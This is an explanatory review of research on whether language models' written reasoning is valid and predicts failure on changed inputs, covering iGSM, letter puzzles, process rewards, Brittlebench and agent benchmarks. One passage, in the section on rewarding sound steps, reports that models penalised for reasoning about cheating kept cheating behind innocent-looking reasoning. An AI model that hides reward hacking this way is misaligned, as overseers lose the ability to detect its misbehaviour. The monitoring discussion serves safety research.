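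The maintainers found these faults by reading the finished patch, without the agent's trace. Their review is evidence against relying on test results alone, but it doesn't show that reading traces would have helped.

It also gives little support to the AgentLens tiers. If maintainers rejected half of the passing patches in the AgentLens set, including every Lucky Pass, nearly four-fifths of the rejected patches would still come from runs rated Solid or Ideal. This comparison is rough because the two studies had only one model in common, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their projects only partly overlapped. A blind review of patches from all three tiers would show whether maintainers reject the Lucky ones more often.

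## Small models whose reasoning a program can check

Reviewers of coding agents disagree about what counts as good work, partly because there are many ways to fix the same bug. Researchers can avoid this disagreement by generating school maths problems in which every step of a solution is either right or wrong, and checking each step with a program.

Ye, Xu and colleagues wrote such a generator, called iGSM, for *Physics of Language Models* (2024). Its problems imitate GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, but the generator records exactly which quantities each answer depends on. To test whether language models learn to reason or only memorise templates, Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on iGSM alone, so no test problems could have leaked into the training data from the internet. The harder version of iGSM has at least 90 trillion solution templates, far too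 many for a model of that size to memorise. The models solved 99% of new problems of familiar length, and many problems longer than any in their training data. Ye and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to reason and that they planned their solutions before writing them.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) also used iGSM, but they asked whether the model's written derivation is right when its answer is right.

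### The manatee problem

One of their problems gives four facts about a small world of habitats, animals and organs:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, which means dividing every result by 23 and keeping the remainder. This keeps the numbers small.

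| Step | Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *w*, ilea per manatee | Given | 18 |
| 2 | *A*, manatees per marsh | 3 + *w* = 21 | 21 |
| 3 | *Q*, salivary glands per manatee | *A* | 21 |
| 4 | *m*, organs per manatee | *Q* + *w* = 39 | 16 |
| 5 | *z*, organs per marsh | *A* × *m* = 336 | 14 |

The solution takes five operations and doesn't involve the walruses. The problem never mentions the total number of organs per manatee, so the solver has to work out that it needs this total and which quantities make it up.

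The checker applies four tests to a trace:

- Every symbol must have a definition before the trace uses it. Calculating *z* before *m* would fail.
- Each step must use exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes for it.
- The arithmetic must be right modulo 23. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail.
- The trace must end by defining the quantity in the question. Stopping at *m* would fail.

The test of inputs matters most for brittle reasoning. Suppose a model writes step 4 as *A* + *w* instead of *Q* + *w*. Both *A* and *Q* are 21, so the arithmetic is right and the final answer is still 14. But the model has added the number of manatees to the number of ilea, which makes no sense. If the problem instead gave each manatee 2 salivary glands, the right answer would be 6, but the faulty step would still lead to 14.

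The checker can miss errors because it doesn't examine how a step combines its inputs. In one trace, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. The answer was wrong, but the trace passed because the step used the right six quantities.

### Problems longer than any in training

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on problems of up to 15 operations. Every training problem came with a valid trace with no unnecessary steps. They tested the model on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths.

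| Operations | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace | Share of those invalid traces that pass all syntactic and arithmetic checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 63% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 55% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51% |

On problems that take 23 operations, a reader who checked only the notation and the arithmetic would have missed about half of the invalid traces that ended in correct answers. To find those, the reader would have to compare each step with the wording of the problem.

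The checker's verdict was good evidence about the run it examined. At 23 operations, the answer was right in 94% of runs with a valid trace and 32% of runs with an invalid one. But a reviewer usually wants to know how the model will do on the next batch of inputs, and the traces were almost no help in predicting that. At 15 operations, 98.3% of runs had both a correct answer and a valid trace. At the same error rate per operation, about 97% of runs at 23 operations would have had both, but only 39.7% did.

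So a reviewer with a nearly perfect checker, reading thousands of runs of familiar length, would have approved a model that did badly on slightly longer problems. Those problems only need more steps of the same kinds, so a sound method should have handled them. In this case, the weakness appeared in the traces only when the problems got longer.

### How a wrong step reaches a right answer

At 23 operations, 384 of the traces behind correct answers had faults that could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. In 234 of them, the model used a wrong quantity that happened to have the same value as the right one, as in the *A* + *w* example. One problem defined a stork's thalamus as 7 more than an owl's organs, but the model added 7 to the owl's cells, and both quantities were 0. In another 119 traces, a later step multiplied the error by zero.

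These faults closely fit the definition of brittle reasoning, since the written steps work only for particular numbers. Anyone can confirm this by substituting other numbers. It is less clear whether the model would repeat the mistake with other numbers, since it might write a different trace. Puduppully and colleagues could have tested this by changing the constants in those 384 problems and rerunning the model, but they did not.

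The 31.6% also needs some care because nearly half of the invalid traces at 23 operations failed to parse. Some of those failures are slips of notation, such as writing a capital *U* for a quantity the model had called *u*. Counting only the 384 traces with substantive faults lowers the share to 16%.

Zeros are also unusually common in iGSM. A total is zero whenever the problem puts nothing in that category, and any product that includes that total is also zero. About 15% of the problems have 0 as their answer. In ordinary word problems, a larger share of the same mistakes would probably have produced wrong answers and lowered the score.

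The original models also seem to have been better. Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of runs at 23 operations had both a correct answer and a valid trace, nearly twice the share in the new study. Even if every answer had been correct, at most 23.2% could have had invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe but could not match those results; doubling the training hardly helped. The accuracy of their models differed by about ten percentage points at 23 operations, but the share of correct answers with a valid trace stayed between 68% and 71%.

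### Traces from the wrong problem

To see how much the content of a trace matters, Puduppully and colleagues trained more models on damaged traces but kept the problems and answers correct.

In the "swapped" version, each training problem came with a trace from a different problem, and the model learned to write irrelevant traces. In one test problem, a bass has 11 of one type of bone and a shark has the same number of another type. The question is how many bones the shark has. The model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, each with a value of 0, and then correctly answered 11.

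For the "shuffled" version, the researchers shuffled the words, numbers and symbols in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. Shuffling the first 10% of sentences scrambled about 21% of the text, because they always shuffled whole sentences. They also trained another model to give only the answer.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
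| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

No trace from the swapped or shuffled models passed the checker. A program that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so the swapped model was close to guessing on problems longer than the ones it was trained on.

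The swapped model scored 82% largely because the test had many short problems. Nearly half had four operations or fewer, and the model got almost all of those right, but its accuracy fell to 30% at 11 operations. The model also did slightly worse than the one that wrote nothing. The traces about canned peas were therefore useless, and the network was solving the short problems without using any written working.

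The shuffled traces are the better evidence that a trace can be useful without being valid. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the checker rejected every trace, but the model still solved 75% of the problems with exactly 15 operations. The model with no trace solved 25%, so the rejected traces must have helped a lot.

This result is less surprising given that the checker rejects a whole trace if its opening is unreadable. After the jumbled opening, the model wrote normal sentences. In a published example, the first readable sentence uses a value of 13 for a symbol *B* that no readable sentence has defined, and the model continues from there. The opening is often the easy part, and a network of this size can apparently do a few operations without writing them out. Shuffling the first 10% may have done no harm because the model could do that part silently. Shuffling half of the sentences hid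 too much, and on problems of 20 operations the advantage over writing no reasoning disappeared.

Results from mazes had suggested that a trace's content matters even less. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, used logs of a search algorithm exploring each maze as the correct traces. Models trained on logs from unrelated mazes kept much of the benefit of correct ones, and did best of all on some new types of maze. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the new mazes changed the layout inside a grid of fixed size, while a longer iGSM problem requires more calculations in sequence. A network can do only a limited number of sequential calculations before it has to output an intermediate result.

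### A shortcut that looked like planning

Ye and colleagues had taken the models' short solutions as a sign of planning. The models almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need for the answer, so they seemed to choose the necessary steps in advance.

Puduppully and colleagues noticed that a simpler rule would give the same result. Every training problem asks for the last quantity in the chain, the one nothing else depends on, so a model that always worked towards the end of the chain would look as if it were selecting what the question needed. In the manatee problem, the last quantity is organs per marsh. If the question were about salivary glands instead, steps 4 and 5 would be unnecessary, but a model using the shortcut would do them anyway.

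They tested this by changing only the question in each problem. On problems of 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities computed were ones needed to answer the old question, although such quantities made up only 18% to 28% of the unnecessary ones available.

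The experiment shows that the old question still influenced the model. But more than 90% of the correct solutions to the new questions still had no unnecessary steps, so Puduppully and colleagues overstate the result when they write that minimality fails. The shortcut did no visible harm to accuracy, which was 86.9% with the new questions and 84.5% with the old ones, because an extra step makes a solution longer without making its answer wrong. Ye and colleagues also found evidence of planning in the network's internal activity, which showed that it had worked out which quantities were necessary before it wrote anything. The new study didn't repeat that work.

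Two models trained on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not, solved 67% and 69% of the problems with 23 operations. Models trained on tidy traces, which calculated only the needed quantities, solved 58% and 47%. The first two models did worse than the others on problems with 15 operations, so the extra calculations didn't help in general. They had probably seen longer traces in training, which would make long problems more familiar. A reviewer who preferred tidy solutions would have picked a model that did worse on the longer problems.

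### Letter puzzles and the "mirage"

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used even simpler problems. Their models transformed short strings of letters with operations such as these:

- "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY.
- "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA.

Zhao and colleagues trained models on problems that apply two operations in a row to a string of letters. The trace is the string after the first operation. For example, rotating APPL gives NCCY, and shifting NCCY gives CCYN. They trained the models on some pairs of operations and tested them on others.

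| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct middle string | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% | 100% |
| All except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |

A model trained only on "rotate, shift" kept rotating first even when the problem specified shifting first. For example, it wrote NCCY as the intermediate result instead of PPLA. Its final answer was right every time because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order.

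Zhao and colleagues then introduced an operation that reverses the string. Reversing and shifting APPL gives ALPP in one order and PPAL in the other, so here the order does matter. Models that had learned one order got every answer wrong when tested on the other. This nearly demonstrates that the fault in the trace leads to failure. The middle string showed that a model with a perfect score was ignoring the order of the instructions, and the score fell to zero when the order mattered. The demonstration is incomplete because the models that failed had trained on a different pair of operations from the ones with the perfect score.

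In the other half of the table, when the models were first given "shift, shift", they wrote the correct middle string and then gave a wrong answer nearly every time. A reviewer who saw only the middle string would have found nothing wrong. In a related test, a few answers were right by luck, on strings such as ANAN, which becomes NANA whether it is rotated or shifted.

After training on four-letter strings, the models also solved no problems with three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after further training on these puzzles. Both solved every problem with two operations but almost none with one or three.

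Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Some of their tests are too harsh to support that claim. In one, the model trains only on "shift, shift" and then has to do "rotate, rotate". It has never been shown or told what "rotate" does, so no solver could succeed. The models also failed much fairer tests that combined familiar operations.

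They also offer a mathematical bound:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *B* is the largest possible error on one problem, *n* is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that the error must rise. In the tests on new combinations, none of the test problems could have occurred in training, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2*B*. Since the error can't exceed *B* anyway, the theorem can't be used to predict the results of those tests.

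Narrow training explains much of the rigidity. A model trained only on four-letter strings is unlikely to learn that length can vary, and models trained on text of more varied lengths did better. Adding examples of an unfamiliar combination, at about 0.015% of the data, was enough for the models to learn it quickly. The iGSM models, trained on problems of every length up to 15 operations, still solved most problems with 20.

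### Rewarding sound steps

If models can reach right answers through wrong steps, developers could try rewarding the steps, an approach called process supervision that predates today's reasoning models. Puduppully and colleagues recount that in 2022, Uesato and colleagues had people label the errors in GSM8K solutions. Rewarding correct steps gave about the same accuracy as rewarding correct answers, but fewer of the right answers came from wrong steps. Most published training methods for reasoning models since then, including the one for DeepSeek's R1, have rewarded mainly the final answer.

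Two papers from 2026 report that judging the reasoning can raise scores as well. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, split the work between two models. A planner writes the reasoning, and an executor, which never changes, reads it and writes the answer. During training, the planner's reward is

0.5 × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × quality × uplift.

A separate model, trained to recognise flawed reasoning, grades the plan's quality from 0 to 1. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it. Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three attempts alone and in all three with the plan, and the plan's grade is 0.9. The reward for a right answer is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.80. A plan with the same grade that didn't change the executor's success rate would get 0.50.

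With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the planner, this reward raised the average score on coding tests to 54.9%, from 52.3% with a reward for correct answers alone. When Han and colleagues dropped the uplift and simply added the quality grade, which rewards reasoning for looking sound, the score fell to 51.6%, slightly lower than with the correct-answer reward alone.

The paper has no test designed with changed inputs, but two of its maths tests come close to one. GSM-Hard takes problems from GSM8K and puts in much larger numbers. The planner with the new reward scored 89.2% on GSM8K and 51.8% on GSM-Hard. With the reward for answers alone, it scored 87.0% and 47.8%. The new reward raised both scores, but the drop between them only shrank from 39 points to 37. Larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder, so part of that drop isn't brittleness.

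Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, train a model by rewarding stable reasoning steps. They add a little random noise to the model's internal state at the end of each step, and the step earns a high reward if the model's probable answers hardly change. A second term in the reward keeps the model from earning it with empty steps. On six maths tests, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 averaged 71.8% after this training, compared with 69.6% after training on answers alone and 68.6% before either kind of training.

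Wang and colleagues report that the advantage also holds on data unlike the training set. For example, a model they trained on hard competition problems scored 91.6% on GSM8K, compared with 89.4% after training on answers alone. But adding noise to a model's internal state is a poor substitute for changing the question. A model that confidently applies a shortcut could be very stable under noise and still fail when the shortcut stops working.

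These gains are real but small, and neither team rewarded steps that a program had proved correct. The clean iGSM model is a discouraging precedent because it was trained only on valid traces and still wrote invalid ones on longer problems. But training a model to copy good examples is different from rewarding its own good steps, and iGSM would be convenient for testing such rewards. A researcher could reward traces that pass the checker on problems of up to 15 operations, then test the model on problems with 23.

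Rewarding a model for the text of its reasoning also risks teaching it to hide cheating. Puduppully and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for reasoning about cheating. The models kept cheating but wrote innocent-looking reasoning, which would have made the cheating harder for a reviewer to detect.

### Should anyone read a trace as thought?

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that reasoning text makes models more accurate, but not that it shows a reader how the models think. Part of their argument is that when the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing in the training requires the text before it to be a correct derivation. A trace may also be fluent because developers worked to make it readable. An early version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and the company used extra data and filtering to reduce this in the version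 it released.

Kambhampati and colleagues also criticise DeepSeek's excitement about an "aha moment", when R1 wrote "aha" in the middle of a solution. A person who says this has usually just realised something. The researchers argue that the model has no such internal state to change, and that the "aha" only adds one more word to the text it is working from. This is a good reason not to take the word at face value, but it doesn't rule out that the model wrote it because its calculations had detected a mistake in the earlier text. Finding out would require looking inside the network.

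*Beyond Semantics* concludes that it is unwise to rely on reasoning text for safety monitoring until there is better evidence that the text corresponds to what the model computes. The iGSM results support only part of this conclusion. They show that a right answer and a readable trace don't guarantee a valid derivation, especially on unfamiliar problems, but also that checking the trace was a good way to tell right answers from wrong ones, even at 23 operations.

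Puduppully and colleagues, including Kambhampati, are more cautious in the newer paper, describing their conclusions as "deliberately narrower" than the claim that chain of thought doesn't matter. An invalid trace doesn't prove that the network did no useful reasoning internally, and they didn't test whether the traces were faithful. They also accept that monitoring can be useful even when traces are imperfect. Their main claim is that traces reliable on familiar problems may not stay reliable on harder ones.

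The researchers caution against extrapolating directly from their small models to frontier systems, which differ in much more than size. The iGSM model learned from error-free solutions, so it never saw an example of noticing an error and going back, which current reasoning models do routinely. It also wrote in a rigid format and had no tools. Leading models have trained on such a vast range of problems that it is hard to say what is unfamiliar to them, and tests with reworded questions show more directly how they cope.

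Larger models' traces could be less informative in one respect. The small model could reliably do about four operations without writing anything, and Ye and colleagues found that networks with more layers solve longer problems. A much deeper network can presumably do more of an easy task without writing it out, which makes its written steps a weaker guide to the answer.

When a task is too long for a model to do silently, the model has to use its written reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues cite a study by Emmons and colleagues in which models struggled to hide their behaviour from monitors when a task required written reasoning. That is encouraging for people who review agents on long tasks, but a trace can be necessary and still be wrong. The iGSM model needed its trace on problems with 23 operations, where a model with no trace was close to guessing, yet nearly a third of its correct answers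 came with an invalid trace.

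## Rewording the inputs and grading the reasoning

Researchers can reword ordinary test questions without changing the correct answer, instead of looking for problems that are unfamiliar to a leading model. Sound reasoning should usually reach the same answer after the rewording, and comparing the traces from before and after might show why some answers change.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a Meta project released in March and revised in October, made four kinds of change:

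- Word-level changes add typos, drop small words such as "of", split or merge words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question.

They applied these changes to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests, and the other two are GSM8K and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

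GPT-5 compared 2,400 original and altered multiple-choice questions to check that the four riskiest word-level changes had not affected the answers. It found only five where the change had damaged something essential, for example by splitting the phrase "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. The altered questions can still be much messier than real ones, since the default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo.

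The table gives the accuracy lost on the multiple-choice tests, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
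| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Many evaluators use that setting to save compute, but it makes the GPT-5 row a lower bound on what the model can do. Both commercial models are also well behind current ones. The effects varied a lot between benchmarks, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level loss runs from 4 to 17 points.

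A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting any swap, even between models with nearly equal scores. Padding with quotation marks or new lines reshuffled the ranking the most. Of the two commercial models, Claude had a higher average score than GPT-5 under all 15 changes.

On HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The score fell because the models copied damaged words from the question into their code, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which can't run even though the intended calculation is right. A developer who saw only the score, and not the programs, might conclude that typos had left the model unable to program. The check that the changes preserved meaning didn't cover HumanEval, where a split word can matter much more than in ordinary prose.

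### How much of the variation comes from wording

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard for it or because of how somebody worded it. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by scoring every answer 1 or 0 and splitting the variance of the scores:

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

The first part is item difficulty, and the second is sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four wordings.

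| Question | Scores | Average score | Variance within the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets 10 of 16 answers right, or 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, which is about 0.234. The average variance within a question is 0.25/4, or 0.0625. The remaining 0.172 or so is the variance of the question averages, 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. Wording therefore accounts for 0.0625/0.234, or about 27%, of the variance. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score.

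The brittleness score can mislead when comparing models. If the model in the example learned to answer question 2 correctly in every wording, its total variance would fall to about 0.109 and its brittleness score would rise from 27% to 57%, even though it would be more accurate and no more sensitive to wording. Benchmarks are affected in the same way. Wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this is because the models have become similarly good at the subject matter.

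Across the benchmarks, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so the method counts random variation between attempts as an effect of wording.

### Grading the traces before and after

An appendix to *Brittlebench* examines whether the changes damaged the reasoning as well as the answers. It covers one model, Claude Opus 4.5, on versions of the six multiple-choice tests with typos, missing small words and extra spaces.

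Romanou and colleagues first compared Claude with and without a written chain of thought. Accuracy fell from 93.0% on the original questions to 90.6% on the altered ones with the chain of thought, and from 92.0% to 89.2% without it. Writing out the reasoning reduced the loss by only about 0.4 points, although the sample was large enough for the difference to be statistically significant.

GPT-5, this time with its reasoning switched on, then graded the traces from 0 to 100 on coherence, completeness, clarity and how well the reasoning justified the answer. The grades on these criteria rose and fell together so closely that Romanou and colleagues used only the overall grade. It averaged 89.2 for the original questions and fell for the altered ones, by 2.61 points according to one part of the appendix and 2.15 according to another.

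Higher grades went with correct answers. The reported coefficient, 0.011, appears to mean that each extra grade point went with a 1.1-percentage-point higher chance of a correct answer. If so, a 2.15-point fall in the grade would correspond to a fall of about 2.4 percentage points in accuracy, which is almost exactly the fall observed. This match is consistent with worse reasoning causing the lost accuracy, but does not prove it.

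But the study can't establish that, because the judge saw the correct answer. Romanou and colleagues removed Claude's final choice from the trace and told the judge to ignore whether Claude was right, but a judge with the answer key can usually tell when an argument leads to the wrong option. The grade may therefore partly reflect the error it is supposed to explain. A difficult question could also lower both the grade and the chance of a correct answer. They didn't run a mediation test, which would estimate how much of the drop in accuracy was due to the drop in reasoning quality.

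Wrong answers are unlikely to explain the whole fall in grades, though. Claude got an extra 2.4% of the questions wrong after the changes. Even if the grade for each of those had dropped from 89 to zero, the average would have fallen by only about 2.1 points. So the judge probably gave lower grades to many traces that still ended in the right answer. Those traces might contain early signs of trouble, or they might just be less tidy because Claude had to work out what a misspelt word meant.

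A grade for coherence and clarity can also miss serious damage to the reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on questions from a graduate economics exam fell from 62.2% to 49.1% when researchers added an irrelevant passage. The substance of the models' reasoning got worse, but its coherence and the form of their explanations did not. A judge using a rubric like the one in *Brittlebench* might have seen little change.

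### Agents and reworded instructions

Misreading the instructions can do more harm in an agent task than in a multiple-choice question, because an agent can spend many steps on the wrong task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents did 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed an earlier check for errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files.

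Their measure of robustness is

robustness = accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1.

An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the changed ones scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues calculated this for three changes:

- For prompt robustness, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction.
- For environment robustness, they altered such things as date formats and the names of tool parameters.
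- For fault robustness, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

The ratio compares only totals. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1. The variance split in *Brittlebench* would count all 20 changes.

Most agents scored close to 1 on faults and format changes, but they differed widely on paraphrases. The better models lost little on τ-bench, while several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues' explanation is that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often does no harm. An agent searching the web may follow a different line of inquiry and never return to the right one.

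They also measured predictability by asking each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was of success on a scale from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. Discrimination is the chance that a successful task received a higher confidence rating than a failed one. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the failures. The third measure, based on the Brier score, combines both properties:

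predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent is 90% confident that it will succeed at each of two tasks but succeeds at only one, its squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81. These average 0.41, so the agent scores 1 − 0.41, or 0.59.

Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance for deciding which results to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to report which of its own successes are doubtful, which is a reason to have a person or another system read the trace.

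Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the traces for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. It found far fewer violations in the newest models. The researchers do not report whether an agent that passed a task while breaking a rule was more likely to fail once they reworded the instruction.

The researchers had each agent do each task five times with identical instructions, and they switched off the deliberate randomness in the model's output where the model allowed it. The results still varied a good deal from run to run. Some of what *Brittlebench* attributes to wording could easily be this kind of noise, although multiple-choice answers are probably steadier than long agent runs.

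*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) studies agents that operate software through its windows and buttons. Of 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51%) included a wrong turn or a repeated action that made no progress. Wrong turns occurred in 46% of successful runs with short instructions and 37% of those with detailed instructions, a difference that the success rate does not show. But short instructions also leave out information, so some extra searching is reasonable and need not mean that the agent is brittle.

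### Problems that defeat the familiar method

Rewording is a limited test of reasoning because it leaves most shortcuts intact. For example, an agent that always picks the longest option will do just as well on a question full of typos. A stronger test changes the problem itself so that the usual method stops working.

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each of 279 difficult problems from American school mathematics competitions. Both versions stay close to the original text but have a new answer. The original method still solves the "simple" version but fails on the "hard" one. The researchers tested 18 models, all now far out of date.

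| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The hard versions also need more advanced mathematics, so even a solver that reasoned soundly would probably lose some accuracy. Huang and colleagues looked for the causes of failure by reading incorrect solutions to hard versions where the model had solved the original or the simple version. From 20 such errors, they estimated that memorised methods caused about 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These estimates are rough, and they imply that most of the errors had other causes.

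In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the solver must find the probability that the three sit in a row. Of the 120 possible choices, 10 are three people in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, three presenters are chosen in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 720 ordered choices. The second presenter must sit in the middle, which allows 10 seats and two arrangements of the neighbours, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude reduced the new condition to the old one, that all three sit together, and answered 1/12.

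A reviewer who had read a correct solution to the original problem would have found nothing wrong with it, because counting groups of neighbours is a sound method for that problem. At most, the reviewer might have noticed that the model never explained why the method applied. The model's mistake was using the same method on a different problem. This seriously limits trace review, because a model can be brittle even when all of its reasoning on the original inputs is valid.

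In 20 further attempts at the hard version, Claude was right ten times and made this mistake in only three of its ten failures. o1-mini was more consistent on another problem, which originally asked for all the integers that solve an equation. The new version changed the equation and asked for only the smallest solution. o1-mini correctly found the solutions 10 and 13, but gave both as its answer. It failed five of 20 attempts, all with this same mistake. It was still answering the original question, much as the iGSM models kept calculating quantities that only an earlier question had needed.

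Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem with its solution before asking the new one. This raised nearly all the models' scores on the simple versions. On the hard versions, the example corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong, and most models gained less than five points overall. For the larger commercial models, the number of newly wrong answers equaled 18% to 40% of the errors they made without the example. This is better evidence that a familiar method can mislead a model than what reviewers find by reading failed solutions afterwards, because the researchers controlled whether the model saw the method.

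Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, cast some doubt on the idea that models blindly reuse old methods. For 115 of the same problems, they had an AI model label each step in six newer models' traces with one or more of eleven problem-solving techniques, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into cases. They then compared the mix of techniques between versions of the problems, on a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no techniques in common).

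If the models were simply repeating themselves, the mix of techniques should hardly change. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, it differed from the original by 0.043 on the simple versions, where accuracy was 94%, and by 0.066 on the hard ones, where accuracy was 84%. All six models had lower accuracy and a larger shift in technique on the hard versions. The models were evidently responding to the change. But the labels are very broad, and a struggling model may try more special cases or check its work more often without giving up the wrong method. Song and colleagues accept that models may still misuse particular techniques.

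### Predicting a failure from the original trace

Each of these studies looks at traces and changed inputs, but none of them tests whether flaws in a trace predict failure when the input changes. Testing this would mean grading the traces of correct answers on the original inputs, then changing the inputs and comparing how often the agent fails where its original trace was flawed with how often it fails where the trace was sound. No published study appears to have done this.

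The closest work is Hegde's *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), which turns a written solution into a small program. In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every calculation is right, but the first step makes no sense because it multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten.

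Hegde's software replaces each number with the quantity it came from, so the last step becomes the price times the number of eggs left. If the price rises to $5, the program predicts 205. The model's answer to the changed question was 450, and the correct answer is 45. Hegde counts the trace's failure to predict the model's answer as evidence against the trace.

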